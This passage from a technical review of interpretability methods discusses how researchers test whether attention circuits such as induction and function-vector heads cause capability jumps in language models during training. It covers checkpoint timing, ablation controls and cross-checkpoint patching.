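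Checkpoint spacing limits all these methods, because when the circuit and the ability both change between the same two checkpoints, nobody can tell which changed first. Between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens, the same head's attention to the induction target rose from 4 to 172 times the baseline. Xu dates the head's formation to 6.3 billion, the first checkpoint above the threshold of 50, but it could have crossed that threshold anywhere in a gap twice as wide as Olsson and colleagues' whole window. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the full set of Pythia checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart after step 512. They date a jump to the midpoint between the last checkpoint without the ability and the first with it, so the date could be off by 500 steps, or about a billion tokens, either way. For OLMoE,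 another open model, the earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens and already contains induction heads, so it gives only a latest possible date for their formation.

### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments that induction heads provide most in-context learning, the first being that the two develop at the same time. They followed one training run for each of 34 transformers, including attention-only models and models with MLPs, both with one to six layers, larger models of up to 13 billion parameters, and a few models with a modified architecture. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the same period in which the in-context learning score rose. The score then stayed level. Ordinary one-layer models showed neither change.

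Other measurements changed in the same window. The loss curve had a visible bump there, the only stretch of training in which the loss began to fall faster instead of levelling off. Olsson and colleagues also recorded the loss on 10,000 individual tokens at each checkpoint and reduced these lists to two dimensions. Each model's path through this space turned sharply during the window.

After the window, a model was better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name had already appeared. It was worse at predicting "Potter" at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This new mistake is more informative than the timing, because a head that copies what came next last time would produce it and a general improvement would not. However, the mistake comes from a single passage, and although it shows that the models had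 started to use induction, it doesn't show how much of the 0.25-nat rise came from induction.

Olsson and colleagues called this evidence correlational and listed several weaknesses:

- The larger models had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, at doubling intervals. For most of them, the checkpoints around the window fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside it. The small models had 200 checkpoints each and give much better evidence.
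- A common cause is possible, since the models may have only just learned to combine heads in different layers.
- Apart from the runs that tested a second dataset, the models saw the same tokens in the same order.

The 34 models were trained on tokens in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text could have set off the change in all of them, and they are not 34 independent observations. Olsson and colleagues retrained the small models on a dataset of internet books and saw the same change, which makes that explanation less likely. They also found no scheduled change in the training settings that matched the window. That check is less convincing for the small models, because they went through the change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens and the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion.

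The one-layer models are a useful control, but they lack every mechanism that needs two layers of attention. Their failure to improve therefore fits any explanation that relies on combining layers, including induction heads.

### Why a single coincidence is weak evidence

Suppose a model has 144 attention heads, each head changes once, and the changes fall at random times. The chance that a window covering 1 per cent of training contains at least one change is then 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴, or 76 per cent. A researcher who finds a jump and then searches for a head that changed at the same time will probably find one, whether or not any head caused the jump.

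Real changes are unevenly spread over training, which makes the problem worse. If 60 per cent of the heads change during the first 5 per cent of training, a 1 per cent window in that period contains about 17 of those changes. Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B, which has 128 heads, suggest such crowding. Between the checkpoints at 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, the number of induction heads passed five, the numbers of heads attending to the previous token and to their own position each passed 30, and the share of heads acting as attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text, passed a tenth. Closer checkpoints might separate these changes, but with the existing ones, a jump in that interval would coincide with all of them.

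Choosing the type of head before looking at the timing removes much of this problem. Olsson and colleagues did this, since their test for induction heads does not use the in-context learning score. Baherwani and colleagues instead searched for the relevant heads after locating the jump. They took each head's attention pattern from the checkpoint after the jump, placed it in the checkpoint before the jump, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. Many of the top heads were turning into attention sinks, so they filtered these out. Some of the remaining heads had patterns that make sense for the task, such as attending to the previous token. Because a head found by comparing two checkpoints must have changed between them, the evidence here comes from the effect of moving its pattern, not from its timing.

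### Matching dates across seeds

Repeating the run with different seeds is a much better test if the jump comes at different times in different runs. Baherwani and colleagues trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The ability appeared at widely varying points in training, earlier on average in larger models, and some of the smaller models never learned it. All ten runs at 160 million parameters learned the task, as did all ten at 410 million. The researchers illustrate the matching attention patterns with individual runs. Plotting when the head formed against when the jump came, with a point for every run, would be stronger evidence.

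Suppose the attention head forms at a time unrelated to the jump, with an equal chance of forming at any point in the first tenth of training. It would then form within a given window covering 1 per cent of training one time in ten. If the jump comes at different times in ten runs and the head forms within the window around it in every run, the probability of this happening by chance is one in 10 billion. But if the jump comes at the same point in every run, nine of the ten matches add little, because anything that happens on a regular schedule would match just as well. In a study of when induction heads form, Aoyama and colleagues trained models with six combinations of batch and context size, using three seeds for each, and found little variation between seeds. In that setting, changing only the seed would not test the timing well.

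If the ability still jumps at the usual time in runs without the circuit, the circuit is not necessary for it.

Even if the internal change and the jump coincide in every seed, they could still have a common cause. Suppose that in three runs the network becomes able to combine layers after 2, 3 and 5 billion tokens. In each run, an induction head and some other mechanism form 0.1 billion tokens later, and the other mechanism produces the whole jump. The induction head then forms at the same time as the jump in every run, although it contributes nothing. Running more seeds would make the correlation more certain but would not show that the head caused the jump.

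Researchers can also check whether the strength of the internal change tracks capability across random seeds. Chen and colleagues found that models with stronger syntactic attention, a pattern in which heads attend to grammatically related words, were not more capable. This weakens the case that the pattern causes the capability but does not refute it, since a network may need only a certain amount of the pattern and gain nothing from more.

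### Which change came first

An internal change that caused a jump in capability may come before the jump but not after it. Chen and colleagues measured both in three training runs of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. The internal change was in syntactic attention, measured by how often the model's attention heads picked out the word that a given word depends on, such as the verb for its object. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which the model should give the acceptable sentence a higher score than the unacceptable one. Both measures rose sharply during a steep fall in loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps, and syntactic attention clearly rose first in every run. It levelled off while the loss was still falling, and grammatical ability then began to climb. The changes were still sharp on continuous metrics, so a scoring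 threshold is unlikely to explain them.

Syntactic attention developed before grammatical ability, so it could be a cause of that ability. Chen and colleagues later tested this by suppressing syntactic attention during training. But syntactic attention cannot be the whole explanation. It had levelled off before grammatical ability began to rise sharply, so something else must have developed in between.

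The internal change can precede the jump by much longer. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model with 44 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on biographies of invented people. The model quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was, then stopped improving for a long time before it began to learn facts about individuals. During this plateau, the model attended more and more to the person's name at the position just before an answer. Zucchet and colleagues argue that training could not store the facts efficiently until this attention pattern had formed, because the error signal from a wrong birthplace did not reach the part of the text that identified the person.

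In this account, the attention circuit made the jump possible by changing what the rest of the network could learn. A test that required both events to fall in one narrow window would wrongly reject this account. The delay still needs an explanation, however, and there is a competing one. The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge could mean that the model simply had to see several biographies of the same person.

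A circuit that forms after the jump cannot have caused it, but researchers should compare the full curves for the circuit and the ability before concluding that the circuit formed too late. If the ability has completed 80 per cent of its rise when the circuit's score is only 5 per cent of its final value, the circuit probably did not produce that 80 per cent, though it may have produced the rest. But a low score does not prove that the effect is small, because a head that gives the right token a tenth of its attention can still shift the prediction if it writes strongly to the residual stream. The head's contribution to the correct logit is a better measure of its effect than its attention is.

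### Heads at the jump and heads at the end

Finding a circuit in the finished model and tracing its heads back through training can give the wrong date for the internal change, because heads that form later in training can replace earlier ones that did the same thing.

Xu scored each head at eight to ten checkpoints in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each have about a billion active parameters. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the induction target at least 50 times as much as to other positions. Xu then compared the first set of heads to pass with the final set, dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. This ratio was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE, and it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100.

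In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1. In Pythia, a head that was not in the early set later reached 113 times the baseline. OLMo's overlap is low because it gained heads, not because it lost any. One of its three final heads had passed by 2 billion tokens and two by 10 billion, but all three were present only at 3,048 billion. A researcher who waited for all three would date the circuit's formation to more than a thousand times the token count at which the first head was present. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes fading like OLMoE's in a model where 12 of 128 heads exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8 early in training and then declined.

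Removing attention heads shows that turnover among them can be real. Xu tested Pythia heads that formed early and later faded. Removing them at the checkpoint where they had formed lowered accuracy on an artificial induction task by 10.2 percentage points. Removing them at the end of training had no detectable effect, because they had become attention sinks.

A head can remain part of the circuit after its induction score falls. In OLMoE, the head whose induction score fell from 156 to 1 had started attending to the previous occurrence of the current token, which can help other heads perform induction. Removing it from the final model still lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, on a task where the intact model got only about 4 to 5 per cent right.

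Xu had only one training run per model, and other seeds would probably lose and gain different heads. This is another reason to identify the circuit separately in each run, by scoring all the heads at the checkpoints around the jump and tracking the ones found there both backwards and forwards through training.

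## Removing the circuit: what ablation shows

In an ablation, an experimenter disables part of a trained network and measures what the network can no longer do. This can often show whether an ability depends on a circuit or the circuit merely formed at the same time, which timing alone cannot show. The test also takes fairly little compute, because it runs on saved checkpoints and needs no new training.

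### How to remove a head

1. Choose the heads using one set of inputs. For induction heads, this usually means ranking every head by its prefix-matching score on repeated random tokens.
2. Run the model on different prompts, replacing each chosen head's output with something uninformative.
3. Compare the result with the intact model's performance on the same prompts.
4. Remove the same number of random heads, ideally from the same layers, and repeat this with several random draws.
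5. Repeat the comparison on a task that should not need the circuit.

An experimenter who chose heads by their effect on the test prompts would pick some by luck. If none of a model's 1,000 heads mattered, but sampling noise gave their measured effects a standard deviation of one percentage point, removing the ten that looked most important would appear to lower performance by an average of about 2.7 points per head. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, shortlisted heads on 192 prompts, assigned their roles on 200 pairs of prompts, and tested them on 500 others.

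There are three common replacements for a head's output:

| Replacement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Zero | It also removes the constant part of the output, which later layers rely on |
| The head's average output over many prompts | It keeps whatever those prompts had in common |
| The head's output on another prompt (resampling) | It brings in information about the other prompt |

Suppose an attention head adds 5.5 to some direction of the residual stream at repeated tokens and 4.5 everywhere else, so only the difference carries information. Zeroing the head shifts the stream by about 5, far outside its normal range, and that alone may make later layers malfunction. Replacing the head's output with its average, 5, avoids this problem, but the average depends on the prompts. If they all ask for antonyms and the head signals "antonym", the average still carries that signal. Resampling,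 which substitutes the head's output from another prompt, keeps the values realistic, but if the answer to that prompt was "Paris", the replacement may push the model towards "Paris". Part of the measured drop would then come from this push, so experimenters average over many substitute prompts.

The choice between zeroing heads and replacing their outputs with averages can reverse a result. When Wang zeroed groups of heads that supported the right answer, accuracy fell in all six combinations of model and task. With average outputs instead, accuracy fell on one task but rose on the other.

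A head can also act through later heads, by changing either what they copy or where they attend. Olsson and colleagues blocked only the changes in where later heads attend, by holding every later head's attention pattern as it was in the intact model. This isolates what an induction head itself writes, but it would make a previous-token head look almost useless, because that head's role in the circuit is to determine where the induction head attends.

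Full removal exposes this dependence. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B cut accuracy on an artificial induction task from 4.05 per cent to zero, while removing random heads left it at 4.40 per cent. In OLMoE, removing previous-token heads cut accuracy from 4.80 to 0.30 per cent, but removing random heads also cut it to 1.30, so this result is weak evidence about previous-token heads in particular. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that an induction head became much worse at attending to the right token after a single earlier head was removed. A large drop therefore shows that the model uses a head, but not that the head itself produces the answer.

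### The pattern to expect across checkpoints

If a circuit's formation caused the jump, ablating the circuit at each checkpoint should have no effect before the jump, a growing effect during it, and a large effect afterwards. The table gives invented in-context learning scores, in nats, for a circuit that causes the jump and for a passenger, a circuit that forms at the same time but contributes almost nothing.

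| Checkpoint | Intact model | Removing a circuit that carries the rise | Removing a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Early in the jump | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Late in the jump | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| After the jump | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

If another mechanism produced the jump, the ability still jumps across the ablated checkpoints. Repeating the ablation at each checkpoint can therefore identify a circuit that forms at the same time as the jump in every seed but doesn't cause it. It can also identify heads that became important to the ability only later, because removing them during the jump would have little effect.

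However, a component that formed long before the jump can produce the same pattern. Before the jump, the model has hardly any ability to lose, so removing even an essential component barely changes its score. For instance, the table that turns tokens into numbers would pass this test. Researchers therefore need to plot the circuit's own strength alongside the ablation effect and check that the circuit was still forming while the effect grew.

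### The knock-outs of 2022

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations in transformers with one to six layers. They zeroed one head at a time, at checkpoints throughout training, and measured the loss on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each. In the attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the window in which it jumped until the end of training. This is close to the pattern the transition claim predicts, and they regard the ablations as by far their strongest evidence for the models they ablated.

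Removing most of the other heads raised the score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or context, so damaging its general knowledge leaves more for context to contribute. The score can therefore rise while the model gets worse, which is another reason to report the score's two losses separately.

For small models with MLPs, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence as strong that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only medium that they provide most of it. In an attention-only model, in-context learning is essentially a sum of contributions from heads. An MLP can combine the outputs of several heads, so the effects of removing each one no longer add up. If an MLP needs two heads to produce a gain of 0.2 nats, removing either one loses the full 0.2, and the two together seem to account for 0.4.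 Removing one head at a time can also understate its importance, because when two heads do similar work, the final rescaling of the residual stream can mask what each contributes.

Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their larger models. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each ablation takes more compute. They estimate that the compute for a full set of ablations grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model ten times as large needs about 21 times as much. Their evidence for large models is therefore limited to correlation, examples of individual heads, and the resemblance to small models.

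Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a more specific test in a comment published with the paper. His team studied two-layer attention-only transformers and replaced each head's attention with an idealised version of what the head was supposed to do. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99 per cent of the loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65 per cent, and adding matches on the two preceding tokens raised this to about 75 per cent. The remaining quarter or so of that head's effect came from something other than the textbook mechanism.

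### Induction heads or function-vector heads?

Researchers using ablation have reached opposite conclusions about few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) studied Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated two letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. In another, it had to separate pairs such as "grape shark" (fruit, animal) from pairs such as "couch soldier" (furniture, profession). They removed the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores by replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary English text. As a control, they removed random heads from the same layers. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy in per cent with ten examples;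 chance is 50.

| Task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

InternLM2-20B lost less accuracy. On repeated letters, removing the 1 per cent of its heads with the highest induction scores reduced its accuracy from 88.1 to 73.4 per cent, while removing random heads reduced it to 86.9 per cent.

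Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks, where they measured the benefit of examples as ten-shot accuracy minus accuracy with no examples. On a test of classifying sentences as subjective or objective, removing 1 per cent of Llama-3-8B's heads reduced this benefit by 63.8 per cent when they removed induction heads and by 11.8 per cent when they removed random heads. On a hate-speech test, removing induction heads reduced the benefit no more than removing random heads did.

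In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) credit few-shot learning mainly to a different group, function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts that demonstrate a task correctly, inserted that average into prompts with shuffled example answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, used 26 tasks to choose the heads and 19 others to test them, and removed between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads at a time.

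Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. But removing induction heads still did more harm than removing random ones, as Crosbie and Shutova also found. Few heads ranked in the top 2 per cent on both scores, but typical function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, sparing the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Their conclusion differs from Crosbie and Shutova's because of this second test. The results were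 similar when they replaced the removed heads' outputs with zeros, or with the outputs of other heads, instead of averages.

This shows that few-shot learning depends on heads that are not strong induction heads. It is weaker evidence that induction does not matter, because when one head does both jobs, sparing it credits its whole effect to function vectors. Crosbie and Shutova tried to isolate the induction mechanism by leaving the heads in place and blocking only their attention to tokens that had followed tokens like the current one. On repeated letters, doing this to 1 per cent of Llama-3-8B's heads lowered accuracy to 65.3 per cent, nearly as much as removing them. But in the letter tasks the blocked tokens included the examples' labels. Function-vector heads may need to attend to those labels too, in which case the blocking would disable either mechanism. In Wang's study, the function-vector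 heads that supported the right answer gave 34 to 52 per cent of their attention to the labels.

Much of the dispute disappears once the behaviour is specified. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing function-vector heads did more damage to few-shot accuracy, but removing induction heads did more damage to Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. In their models below 160 million parameters, removing either group did not lower the score noticeably more than removing random heads. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 results, but those were strongest for models without MLPs, which Yin and Steinhardt did not test.

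Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three models of about 3 billion parameters. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks, and induction heads mattered more for the in-context learning score. One model was ordinary, one started shallow and grew by duplicating layers, and one ran the same block of layers twice. Removing larger shares of induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, so how much few-shot learning depends on induction heads varies with how the model is built.

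A model with a higher induction score does not necessarily depend more on its induction heads. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, some on natural text alone and others with copying exercises added. The exercises strengthened induction activity, but removing the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer did the most relative damage to the models trained on natural text alone.

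The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as induction. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) separates heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts. Removing the token-copying heads from Llama-2-7B did not affect its accuracy on synonyms, which was already low. Removing them from Pythia 6.9B lowered its accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Pythia had trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models tested on at least 2 trillion, so the two kinds of head may not yet have separated in Pythia.

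*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.82 between function-vector heads and "symbolic induction" heads, which continue abstract patterns such as ABA. Adding a function vector to Google's Gemma 2-2B raised its accuracy on ABA patterns from 1 to 86 per cent without any examples. With seven symbolic induction heads removed, the vector still raised accuracy to 65 per cent. On ABB patterns, accuracy reached 89 per cent with or without those heads. The vector can evidently supply much of what symbolic induction heads normally provide, so treating induction and function vectors as strict alternatives may be misleading.

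### How a real cause can go undetected

When a component is removed, others can compensate within the same run of the model, an effect known as self-repair. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small completing sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to". Several attention heads, called name movers, copy "Anna" to the end. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a backup head that adds only 0.07 to Anna's logit advantage over Tom in the intact model. With the main name movers removed, it adds 0.21, while a random comparison head stays near zero. The drop in performance therefore understates the name movers' contribution.

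A model can compensate for an ablation without having a spare copy of the removed mechanism. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines heads that normally lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted. When the name movers are ablated, these heads attend less to the name and lower its logit less. Two of them account for 39 per cent of the self-repair in this circuit.

Experimenters can measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution with the effect of removing it. If a head adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.6, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.4. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applied this method to individual heads in Pythia 1B on a million tokens of text, using resampling to ablate each head. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was only partial. Experimenters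 can prevent self-repair by holding later components at their outputs from the intact run, or by also removing the components that compensate.

Removing more heads does not always produce a larger effect, because some heads can oppose others. In Pythia-410M, on a task with two possible labels, Wang found that removing the supporting function-vector heads lowered the correct label's log-probability advantage by 0.25 nats, while removing the opposing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups barely changed it, so an experimenter who ran only that test could have concluded that none of these heads mattered. The intact model was right only 54.6 per cent of the time, so it had little ability to explain, but the two groups had opposite effects in every model and task tested.

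### How general damage can look like a cause

Removing enough of any network will make it worse at most things, so the relevant figure is how much more removing the chosen heads hurts performance than removing random ones. In Crosbie and Shutova's repeated-letter task, removing a random 3 per cent of heads lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 11.6 percentage points. Removing the same number of induction heads lowered it by about 28 points more.

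One random set of heads is not enough of a control when the baseline is low. On Xu's artificial induction task, a single random set could shift the final checkpoints' accuracy by several points, so Xu used four to eight sets for each comparison. Random heads can also be too weak a control. In a model where most heads are attention sinks, a random set will consist largely of heads that do little, and almost any working group of heads would seem special by comparison. A stricter control would use heads whose removal raises the loss on ordinary text by the same amount as removing the circuit's heads.

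Tests on other tasks help if performance on those tasks could also have fallen. Crosbie and Shutova found that removing induction heads generally lowered ten-shot accuracy more than zero-shot accuracy, while removing random heads did not. This is good evidence where zero-shot accuracy is well above chance, but in their letter and word-pair tasks it was already at chance and had no room to fall.

A better control is to test whether ablation also reduces the mistakes that the mechanism causes. If induction heads caused the changes that Olsson and colleagues saw in the *Harry Potter* passage, removing the heads should raise the loss on "Dursleys" but lower it on "Potter" after "Mrs". General damage should raise both losses.

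### Necessary now, but not at the jump

Even a well-controlled ablation of a finished model can lead researchers to the wrong cause of a jump. Yin and Steinhardt tracked individual heads through eight checkpoints in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector scores began rising gradually around step 16,000. Many of the final function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. None of the final induction heads had been function-vector heads earlier in training.

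Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, and kept improving gradually. Function-vector heads matter most in the finished models, but they were not yet acting as function-vector heads when the improvement began, so they cannot explain its start. They may explain the later gains.

Ablating a finished model can also make a circuit look unimportant when it was essential earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may be a stepping stone, a simpler mechanism that makes function-vector heads easier to learn. If so, few-shot learning could have needed induction heads to develop, even though the larger finished models barely need them for it. Yin and Steinhardt also consider another explanation, that the same heads perform both induction and something else, and that their induction scores fall as their attention patterns become more varied.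 They think this fits their results less well, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does considerable harm. Ablating the finished model cannot show whether function-vector heads needed induction heads to form. Researchers would have to remove induction heads during training, as Yin and Steinhardt propose, and see whether function-vector heads still develop.

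## Moving the circuit between checkpoints on either side of the jump

Cross-checkpoint patching tests the difference between a circuit before the jump and the same circuit afterwards, which is what a claim about the jump concerns. Ablation instead compares a working circuit with no circuit. In cross-checkpoint patching, an experimenter takes two checkpoints from one training run, one on each side of the jump, and copies some of the attention patterns, activations or weights from one into the other. The experimenter changes nothing else and does no further training.

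### Two directions and the recovered fraction

Installing the later circuit in the earlier checkpoint tests whether the change in the circuit is enough to produce the ability, while restoring the earlier circuit in the later checkpoint tests whether the ability requires that change. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) used an early form of the second test, resetting one layer of a trained network to its weights at an earlier checkpoint and measuring performance without retraining. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) used a version of the first test, moving activations from fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama-7B into the original. Ordinary activation patching runs one model on two inputs, but this study ran both models on the same input, so any difference between their activations came from fine-tuning.

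The usual measure of success is the share of the jump that the patch reproduces:

recovered fraction = (patched − before) / (after − before)

An in-context learning score might rise from 0.15 nats before the jump to 0.40 after it. If installing the later circuit raises the earlier model's score to 0.30, the patch recovers 0.15 of the 0.25 nats, or 60 per cent. A negative fraction means the patch made the earlier model worse. For the reverse patch, which restores the earlier circuit in the later model, the figure is the share of the jump lost, (after − restored) / (after − before).

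The two directions can give very different results. Suppose that a previous-token head and an induction head are useless without each other, and that both form during the jump. Installing either one alone in the earlier model recovers nothing, while restoring the earlier version of either one in the later model loses the whole jump. If the two heads do the same job, installing either one recovers everything, and restoring the earlier version of either one loses nothing. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a case of the second kind within a single model. On a copying task with corrupted input, supplying clean keys and values to the second attention layer brought accuracy back to normal, but removing that layer left the ability largely intact because the first attention layer had already written the answer. Moving a circuit's parts both separately and together,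 in both directions, guards against misreading either case.

The fraction of the jump that a patch recovers also depends on whether it is measured in logits or probability. Suppose the correct token's logit minus its rival's is −2 before the jump, +6 after it and +2 with the patch. The patch then recovers 50 per cent of the jump in logits but 87 per cent in probability, because probability has almost reached its ceiling at +2.

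The method of averaging can change the result too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes moving three heads' contributions between misaligned fine-tuned versions of one model. For one pair, the average scores imply a recovery of about 96 per cent, but averaging the fractions for individual prompts gave 119 per cent, even after excluding the prompts with the smallest gaps between "before" and "after". A small gap can produce a very large fraction, so dividing the average gain by the average gap is safer.

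### Later attention patterns in an earlier model

Baherwani and colleagues installed later attention patterns in the Pythia runs whose jumps they had dated across seeds. They defined each ability by a single prompt, and counted a model as having it once the correct next token was its top prediction. They tested four abilities:

- copying, in which the model sees a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and must supply that number;
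- in-context repetition, such as completing "atten" with "tion" when the whole word appeared earlier;
- pattern completion, such as giving the next number in a numbered list;
- indirect object identification, in which the model must work out which of two people received something.

In-context repetition appeared early even in the smaller models. Most seeds often lacked indirect object identification, even in models about the size of GPT-2 small.

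Baherwani and colleagues ranked the heads by the effect of patching each one alone and left out those that were turning into attention sinks. They then patched the top 16 together into the checkpoint just before the jump. This closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints, and patching more heads closed more of it. They conclude that learning where to attend was the bottleneck for these abilities.

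That conclusion is well reasoned. The patched heads still used the earlier checkpoint's values, so if the patch works, the earlier heads could already pass on the right information once they attended to the right place. The result also counts against the possibility that the patched heads changed alongside the capability without helping to cause the jump, since patching in such a head's new attention pattern should not make the right answer more likely.

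However, Baherwani and colleagues used the same prompt to locate the jump, choose the heads and test them. As with ablation, this will pick some heads by luck, and the 410-million-parameter model has 384 to pick from. The attention sinks among the top heads suggest that this may have happened. Their chance-overlap figures imply that their filter removed about 30 to 70 per cent of the heads in the 410-million-parameter runs. They report no tests with randomly chosen heads or on prompts held back from the selection, so it is unclear how much of the gap an arbitrary set of 16 later patterns would recover.

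As a partial check, they selected heads separately for different copying prompts in seven of the runs at 410 million parameters and compared the resulting sets. On average, the sets had 6 of their 16 heads in common. These shared heads made up 23 per cent of all the heads selected for either prompt, against about 5 per cent expected by chance. Some heads therefore seem to matter for copying in general, but most of a typical set was specific to its prompt. The overlap also varied, from 10 heads in one run to 2 in another. Patching the heads chosen on one prompt and measuring recovery on others would show how much of the jump the shared heads explain.

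### One head and a dip below chance

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) moved a head's weights instead of its attention pattern, and used separate prompts to choose and test their main set of heads. They studied indirect object identification with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Their main score was Mary's logit minus John's.

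Pythia models get worse at this task before they get better. Near the start of training, they prefer the correct name to the other about half the time, as expected by chance. By step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the correct name on only 31.7 per cent of prompts, though it later approached 100 per cent. The 410-million-parameter model fell as low as 29.3 per cent, and the 1-billion-parameter model fell to 36.3 per cent. Nine more runs at 160 million parameters, with different seeds, data orders or starting weights, also dipped below chance. In the original 160-million-parameter run, loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip concerns only the choice between the two names, and at step 2,000 the model's top prediction was neither name on nearly 99 per cent of prompts.

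Dahiya and Blondin began by patching within each checkpoint. At the second "John", they replaced the residual stream in layers 3 to 5 with the values from a matching sentence with a third name, such as Alice, in that place. At step 2,000, this raised the logit difference by 0.953, from −0.753 to +0.200. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered it by 4.123, from +3.790 to −0.333. Random vectors of the same size had almost identical effects, +0.920 and −4.126, so the effects came from losing the original information, not from the values that replaced it. The information at the second "John" therefore hurt the answer early in training and helped it later. The effect of random replacement at the first "John", at "Mary" or at a control position did not change sign in this way.

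They then looked for the heads causing the early harm. They identified 21 of the smallest model's 144 heads on one set of prompts, and tested them on new names and sentence templates by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences in which no name repeats. This raised the logit difference by 0.804. With heads chosen separately for each larger model, it rose by 0.285 at 410 million parameters and 0.381 at 1 billion. Dahiya and Blondin also replaced only the values that the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name with those for another name. In the smallest model, the original name's logit fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's rose by 2.3, so the heads were copying whichever name was there.

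The finished model also has a head that lowers the repeated name's logit, like the heads examined in *Copy Suppression*. Dahiya and Blondin found it by replacing each head in the final checkpoint and picking the one whose replacement hurt the correct answer most. They then followed it back through training. At step 2,000, it gave less than 1 per cent of its attention to the second "John". At step 3,000, as accuracy began to recover, it gave 85 per cent.

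For the transplant, they took this head's query, key, value and output weights from the final checkpoint and put them into the same head at the lowest point of the dip. In the model with 160 million parameters, the logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, and the final model's figure is +3.790. The recovered fraction is therefore

(0.849 − (−0.753)) / (3.790 − (−0.753)) = 1.602 / 4.543 = 0.353.

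| Parameters | Before | With the mature head | End of training | Recovered | Recovered by eight other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| 410 million | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| 1 billion | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% | 5.9% |

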